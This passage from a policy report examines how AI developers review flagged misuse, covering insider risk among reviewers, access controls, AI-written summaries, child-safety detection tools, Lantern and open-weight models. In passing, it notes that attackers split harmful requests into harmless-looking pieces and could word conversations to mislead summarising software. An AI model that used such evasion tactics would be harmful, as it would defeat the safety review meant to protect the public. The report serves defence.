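The second case began on 30 September 2026, when OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. He had worked there since July 2025 and had no authority to attend meetings in the room. Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports that,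 according to prosecutors, he also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files. Combs's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) reports that he was out on bond by 25 November and that his lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case.

A court filing alleges that the engineer used an AI tool for OpenAI staff to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). He was not a misuse reviewer, but a reviewer with a similar tool could find the most dangerous conversations in the archive within minutes. A developer should therefore limit and record what reviewers search for as well as what they open.

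Former and current OpenAI staff had complained for years that too many people at the company had access to too much information. OpenAI kept most of its code in one huge repository. The repository's size may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work separately, under strict controls. One source told AsiaOne that a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security infrastructure in August 2026.

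A case at Twitter is a closer precedent for the theft of user data. In 2019, US prosecutors accused a former engineer there of looking up information on more than 6,000 accounts for Saudi Arabia, although his job did not require him to view it. Spies would also want an AI company's records, because people tell chatbots things they would not post on social media.

Strict secrecy rules can also discourage honest staff from speaking up. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers said the company had put its corporate interests before safety. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator it had brought in, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI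 gave few details, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. But a reviewer who fears dismissal may hesitate to challenge a decision like the one not to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Written rules on what reviewers may show to an auditor or regulator would help both reviewers and the company.

### Controls and their costs

The table lists the estimated cost of seven controls for the service in the staffing example, where 17 specialists on shift read 590 flags a day, about 90 of which are real.

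| Control | What it protects against | Effect on hiring or review |
|---|---|---|
| Background check | Applicants with a false CV or a relevant criminal record | Little delay if it runs during the notice period |
| Security clearance | Foreign ties, debts and other pressures that an ordinary check may miss | Can add months, and needs a government sponsor |
| Splitting a case | One person holding both the dangerous method and the user's identity | About six more people if each handover takes five minutes, or one if staff split only the 90 real cases |
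| Redacted summaries | Needless exposure to names and methods | Faster review, but some missed cases |
| Secure rooms or devices | Copying and photographing | No remote work, and slower responses at night |
| Logged access | Undetected browsing | Almost no delay, but someone has to check the logs |
| Two-person approval | One person opening or closing a case alone | 16 more specialists if two read every flag, or two more if they both read only the 90 real cases |

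#### Checks on people

Pathogen laboratories are an example of strict vetting. In the United States, anyone who works with the most tightly regulated pathogens must pass an FBI security risk assessment before starting and renew the approval at least every three years. For the most dangerous of these pathogens, the laboratory must also judge whether the person is suitable and keep monitoring them for problems.

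Even long-trusted staff can be dangerous. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, sent the letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker's job gave him the expertise and the access. An AI developer takes a similar risk whenever it hires a specialist to review dangerous conversations, so it needs controls that still work when vetting fails.

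Requiring a security clearance for every reviewer would rule out most foreign nationals, and the pool of candidates is already small. Ordinary background checks are probably enough for most of the team, and a developer could give a new analyst low-risk cases while the checks are under way.

#### Splitting a case

The safest way to split a biological case between reviewers is by skill. A virologist reviews the scientific content without learning who the user is, while an investigator examines payments, devices and linked accounts without seeing that content. A third person then combines their findings and sees the full record only if the findings conflict, for instance when a user who claims to be a student pays with a company card.

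Splitting a conversation among several reviewers would be a mistake. Attackers already break their work into harmless-looking pieces, and each reviewer would see only a few of them.

#### Secure rooms

Rules for child abuse evidence offer a model for secure rooms. In US criminal cases, abuse images must stay in the custody of the government or the court. Defence lawyers and their experts can examine them at a government facility but normally cannot take copies. US law also requires a company that preserves abuse material after reporting it to store it securely and limit which staff can see it. Similarly, OpenAI said it would press for the New York Times' lawyers to view its users' chats only in a secure environment.

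A room without phones would prevent the kind of photography that prosecutors allege at OpenAI, but it would slow emergency work. Criminals took over one victim's cloud systems in three hours, and an analyst called at two in the morning might need an hour just to reach the office. Working at home on a locked-down laptop would be faster, but nobody could stop the analyst from photographing the screen. The developer could use software to pause the suspicious account while the analyst travels.

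Child abuse investigators also match files against lists of known images, so that fewer people have to look at the same picture. Conversations about weapons rarely repeat, so matching would help less with them.

#### Logs and second approvals

Logging does not interrupt anyone's work. A system could alert a manager when an analyst who normally opens 36 conversations a day opens 100, or searches for a celebrity's name. No one whose activity is logged should be responsible for checking the logs. OpenAI described a similar arrangement when it said that only "a small, audited" legal and security team could open the chats it had to preserve for the New York Times lawsuit.

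Requiring a second person's approval can prevent a reviewer from misusing access, whereas a log only records the misuse afterwards. Nuclear facilities use a two-person rule for sensitive tasks. Two authorised people must be present, and each must know the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Applying this rule to conversations flagged for biological risk would require two virologists for every case, and a developer may struggle to hire one.

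A developer can avoid much of this burden by requiring a second specialist only for the final decision on a serious case, such as a police referral. A duty manager with no scientific training can check that an analyst has a reason to open a full conversation. In an emergency, one person could open the conversation immediately, and a second could check the reason within an hour.

### Do AI-written summaries hide what matters?

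AI summaries could replace most of this reading. If the specialists in the staffing example spent four minutes reading a summary of each flag and opened the full conversation only for the 118 most worrying flags, they would read 80% fewer dangerous or private conversations in full. The service would also need eight people on shift instead of 17.

The summary has to include the detail that decides the case. In Anthropic's chikungunya case, a summary based on the researchers' later documents could have repeated their milder account of the changes to the virus and made the project sound safe. A summary of the deliberately vague progress reports in one of the toxin cases would have been just as vague. A skilled user could also word a conversation to mislead the software that summarises it.

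If summaries led analysts to dismiss nine of the 90 real cases each day, the team might not notice. To check for such mistakes, another specialist could read the full text of 24 randomly chosen flags from the 472 dismissed each day. At that error rate, the check would find a missed case about every two days, and the team would still need only eight people on shift. The developer would have to accept some extra exposure of dangerous conversations to measure how well the summaries work.

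A summary is also more reliable if it follows a fixed form. For a conversation flagged for biology, the software could list the agent, how the user wanted to modify it, any sign of access to a laboratory, and every point where the user's stated purpose changed. It could link each entry to the messages that support it, so the analyst can read those instead of the whole conversation. For a new capability, though, specialists would first have to read many complete conversations to learn what the form should include.

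## Shared tools and outside vendors for smaller developers

Some AI developers have fewer safety staff than it takes to split a case between a virologist, an investigator and a third reviewer. A company with three or four safety staff has to borrow or buy most of its enforcement. Good tools for finding child sexual abuse material are available, several of them free, because charities and large companies have spent years building them. For biology and hacking, the company can get software that checks text against a rule, but it usually has to write the rule and find a subject expert itself.

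### Finding known abuse images

Hash matching finds copies of abuse images that someone has already identified. Software turns each uploaded image into a hash, a string of digits, and compares it with a list of hashes of known abuse images. Ordinary hashes change completely if one pixel changes, so child safety teams use perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when someone resizes or compresses a picture. Meta's PDQ software reduces an image to a hash of 256 ones and zeros. The hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about half of those digits, while the hash of a resized copy might differ from the original's in five. A common setting treats up to 31 differences as a match. The developer needs only the list of hashes, so it doesn't have to hold the illegal images.

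OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for companies that build products on its models, recommends most of the tools in this table:

| Tool | What it does | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| PDQ (Meta) | Makes image hashes | Free and open source |
| PhotoDNA (Microsoft) | Makes image hashes | Sublicence for eligible companies through Pathways, a free industry programme |
| NCMEC's hash lists | Identify known abuse images, including AI-generated ones | On request to NCMEC |
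| Image Intercept (Internet Watch Foundation) | Matches images against known abuse material | For eligible small businesses and startups |
| Safer (Thorn) | Matches known images and scores new ones | Commercial |
| Content Safety API (Google) | Ranks images and videos for human review | Free to approved organisations |
| OpenAI's image classifier | Scores new images and estimates whether AI made them | Free to approved organisations |

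The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse material and gets it removed, also compiles lists of web addresses and search terms for companies to block. It supplies its full lists to members, whose fees depend on their size. Thorn, an American nonprofit, has a free list of more than 37,000 keywords in several languages. According to Thorn's *Trust and Safety Resources and Tools* (2020), companies whose products take written prompts can also apply for the list.

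Large developers also use these tools. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) lists Thorn's classifier and IWF blocklists among the company's defences, and OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes how the company matches uploads against its own library of hashes and Thorn's.

GIPHY, a library of animated images, adopted Thorn's hash matching service in 2021. Thorn's *For Platforms* claims that GIPHY has since deleted 400% more abuse files than in earlier years. This figure comes from the vendor, and it does not show how many files the service missed.

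### Finding new ones

A newly made image will not match any list, so developers also need classifiers. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes two ways to build them. Engineers can train a classifier on real abuse images, which most organisations cannot legally possess, or combine a nudity detector with software that estimates age. The second method avoids the legal problem but can miss images where the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit.

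Thorn trains its classifiers on real material from trusted sources. Customers can run Thorn's Safer software on their own servers, which limits the data they share, or send images to Thorn through an API. Thorn's *Proactive Solution for CSE and CSAM Detection* lists the image generator developer Stability AI among Safer's users but gives no prices.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a free alternative in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. NCMEC, the nonprofit that receives American companies' mandatory abuse reports, helped train and test it on material from past cases. OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive images, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200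 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 to find about the same number. Reviewers would have less to check and would see far fewer innocent people's private photos.

Three early users, all OpenAI launch partners, also reported results. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. SafetyKit, a moderation vendor, found that the classifier detected 90% of drawings and animations that sexualise children. These figures measure different things, so they can't be compared directly.

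OpenAI (2026) also published the first model card for a classifier of this kind, a document that explains how the model was built and how well it performs. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points to the card's most worrying result. The main signal caught 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3% for other racial groups, so it missed images of Black children two and a half to four times as often. Other providers publish no such cards, so outsiders cannot tell whether their tools are any better. One co-author works at ROOST, a nonprofit that helped OpenAI launch the tool, but the disparity is OpenAI's own figure and is unfavorable to the company.

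The card also reports weaker results for the youngest children and no tests on video, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). It warns that precision in a test can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. For example, a classifier might catch 85% of abuse images and wrongly flag one innocent image in 1,000. On a test set with 1,000 of each, 850 of its 851 flags would be correct. On a service where 10 of a million uploads are abusive, it would produce about 1,000 false flags and eight or nine correct ones. A small developer that planned its staffing from the test result would have too few people to review the flags.

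To get the classifier, a company must show that it can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST offers a free program called Coop that provides review queues, appeals and a built-in reporting form. The developer still has to install Coop on its own servers and find reviewers who can cope with seeing the images. OpenAI recommends training and a well-being programme for these reviewers, and setting those up can take longer than setting up the software.

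### Lantern

Lantern, a programme the Tech Coalition started in 2023, lets companies warn each other about abusers, who often use several services at once. It had 31 members at the end of 2025, including three financial institutions, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*. A member that finds abuse can share a signal, such as a hash, a web address or an account name. Lantern does not ban anyone automatically, and members that receive a signal must check for a violation on their own service before they act.

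In one case, police asked Meta to help investigate a man who was sharing abuse material. Meta passed details to Lantern, and the payments company Block found 18 Cash App accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases. Block closed the accounts and reported them. Block would have struggled to recognise these payments on its own, because transfers to strangers look much the same whatever they are for.

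Members shared 983,602 signals in 2025 and took action against about 31,500 accounts as a result. Those were nearly half of all the signals shared since launch but only about a fifth of the account actions. Reporting results is voluntary, which may explain part of the gap. The mix of signals probably matters more, since 96% were web addresses and hashes and fewer than 1% contained account information. The Tech Coalition wants more account information and newer signals, because members have often already dealt with the older ones.

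Lantern has been of limited use against abuse of AI models. Signals about AI-generated material rose from 327 in 2024 to 5,641 in 2025, but all of them were web addresses shared by social media companies, mostly links to apps that digitally undress people. The Tech Coalition planned a group for AI companies in 2026, and OpenAI began taking part in Lantern that November.

To join Lantern, a small developer would have to pass a review of its legal, ethical and security practices and sign an agreement with the other members. It would also need staff to act on the information it receives. BSR, the consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, noted that this requires dedicated resources. Software can match the hashes and web addresses, but Lantern also carried about 19 pieces of account information a day in 2025. Checking each one for ten minutes would take just over three hours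 a day, a large commitment for a team of three.

### Classifiers for other harms

OpenAI's Moderation API scores text and images for harms such as violence, hate and self-harm, but it has no separate category for biological weapons or hacking. It is free with a rate limit, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), and an engineer could probably connect it in a day. Meta's Llama Guard, a classifier that developers can download and run themselves, sorts prompts and replies into a fixed list of hazards, which in later versions includes weapons of mass destruction.

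OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also free to download, takes a written policy along with the text to judge, and reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. If the policy changes, the developer edits the document instead of relabelling examples and retraining a classifier, so it is much faster to adapt when a model gains a new capability. But reasoning about every message is slow and expensive, so a busy service would need a cheaper classifier in front of the model, like the first of OpenAI's two tiers.

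A classifier also needs a good policy, because even one that follows a bad policy perfectly will make bad decisions. In March 2026, OpenAI released ready-made rules on teen safety in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*. It acknowledged that even experienced teams often get such rules wrong, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers*. A general engineer would find it even harder to write a rule for dual-use biology.

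Bassani and Sanchez's *GuardBench* (2024) compared safety classifiers on 40 test datasets and found that an ordinary model of similar size did about as well without special training. Those models are now old, and an average score across general harms is weak evidence of how well a classifier handles virology, so a developer should test any classifier on its own traffic before relying on it. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's new safety tools*, reported concerns that OpenAI's downloadable classifiers may give users a false sense of security. Attackers can study their own copy of any public classifier in private, so developers should also keep their policies confidential and watch for suspicious patterns across an account.

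ROOST's tools help with the work that follows a flag. Coop's queues can hold any kind of harmful content. Osprey, which came out of the chat service Discord, applies rules to a stream of account activity. For example, an analyst could have it flag any payment card used to open five accounts in an hour. A small developer can therefore get the basic software for account-level detection without writing it.

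### Buying people and sharing warnings

Commercial vendors sell moderation software and supply investigators and general reviewers like those who worked for Facebook. They are most useful to a small developer for specialist skills. If a developer handles 100,000 conversations a day, then at the error rates in the earlier staffing example, about five false flags a day would get past both filters. Reviewing them would take a specialist roughly an hour, which would hardly justify hiring a virologist, a chemist and a malware analyst.

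A vendor serving ten such developers would have about 50 flags a day, enough work for one or two full-time reviewers. Those reviewers would get more practice and might notice the same attacker approaching several clients. However, the vendor would hold sensitive conversations from ten companies, so one dishonest employee or break-in could do more damage. Before sending the first flag, a developer needs to agree with the vendor on who may read what and whether the vendor may use one client's cases to protect another. Negotiating these terms during a surge would use up the time that hiring a vendor was meant to save.

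For other harms, the Frontier Model Forum is the closest equivalent to Lantern that AI developers have. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. But no startups belong to it. Smaller developers mostly have to rely on public threat reports, which can arrive two months after the event, or on a direct warning from a larger company that knows they are affected.

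### Why the child safety model does not fit biology and hacking

Sharing hashes works for abuse images largely because almost every country bans them. Once a trained reviewer has confirmed an image, any company can block it without asking why the user has it. Lists of dangerous microbes and toxins also exist, but discussing them is legal and often useful. Hash matching also does not work on newly written text. Security companies do share hashes of malicious files, but attackers can rewrite their malware, as the Russian-linked group did.

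A warning about a user is also less informative than it is for abuse images. If one company finds such images on someone's account, another has good reason to look at that person. But if Anthropic restricts a toxin researcher on suspicion, a second developer learns only that Anthropic was suspicious. To judge for itself, it would need the conversations, which may contain unpublished research, personal data or a method that neither company wants to spread.

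Lantern's members may share a signal only if the law allows it, their public terms cover it, and it is necessary and proportionate. Those conditions are much harder to meet when the user has probably done nothing illegal. The antitrust bill introduced in July would remove one obstacle, but privacy law would still apply.

Test data is dangerous in both child safety and biology, but child safety has an organisation that can hold it. OpenAI could train and test its classifier because NCMEC gave it controlled access to past cases. A realistic test for a biology classifier needs harmful questions and, ideally, correct answers, and anyone who collected enough of them would have made a manual for attackers. A government laboratory could keep such a collection, run developers' classifiers on it and return only the scores, so that small companies get an independent measure of performance without receiving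 the material. I think this service would help them more than another free classifier that nobody has tested on biology.

An effort against biological misuse could also bring in other industries, as Lantern did. Companies that sell synthetic DNA see orders that an AI developer cannot, just as Block saw payments that Meta could not.

### Models that anyone can run

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The developer cannot see the conversations, and there is no account to ban. The surveillance platform in Mali kept working after Anthropic's ban for this reason. Most safety work on such a model has to happen before release.

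The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement. A model that is good at programming can work out a lot about attacking software without having read about it, and defenders need many of the same skills. Buyers with enough expertise and computing power can also train a downloaded model on whatever the developer left out.

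The method still has an advantage over a ban because it applies to every copy and needs no analyst, but Moonshot cannot correct a mistake after releasing the weights. Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 23 October and the weights on 4 November, so it had at most 12 days to watch how customers used the model before it could no longer withdraw it. Anthropic took up to two weeks just to notice the 2025 espionage campaign. A developer that first kept a model on its own service for several months would have a better chance of discovering dangerous uses, though the delay would annoy people waiting for the weights.

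Other companies can still enforce some rules after a developer releases a model's weights. The largest open models need expensive servers, so many people pay a hosting company to run them. The host has customers' account and payment details and processes every prompt, so it can write a usage policy, run classifiers, ban customers and refer them to the police, much as OpenAI does. A cloud company that only rents out computers normally does not read what its customers run, so it may have to wait for a complaint. Websites that distribute weights can require users to register and can take down versions whose makers advertise that they have removed the safeguards, but they cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

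Attackers can look for the least careful host, so small hosts matter even if they have few customers. Small hosts are also the most likely to need tools built by others. fal, which tested OpenAI's abuse classifier, runs image and video models from many developers. A host could similarly put gpt-oss-safeguard in front of Kimi if it had a sound policy on hacking and someone qualified to review what the classifier flags.
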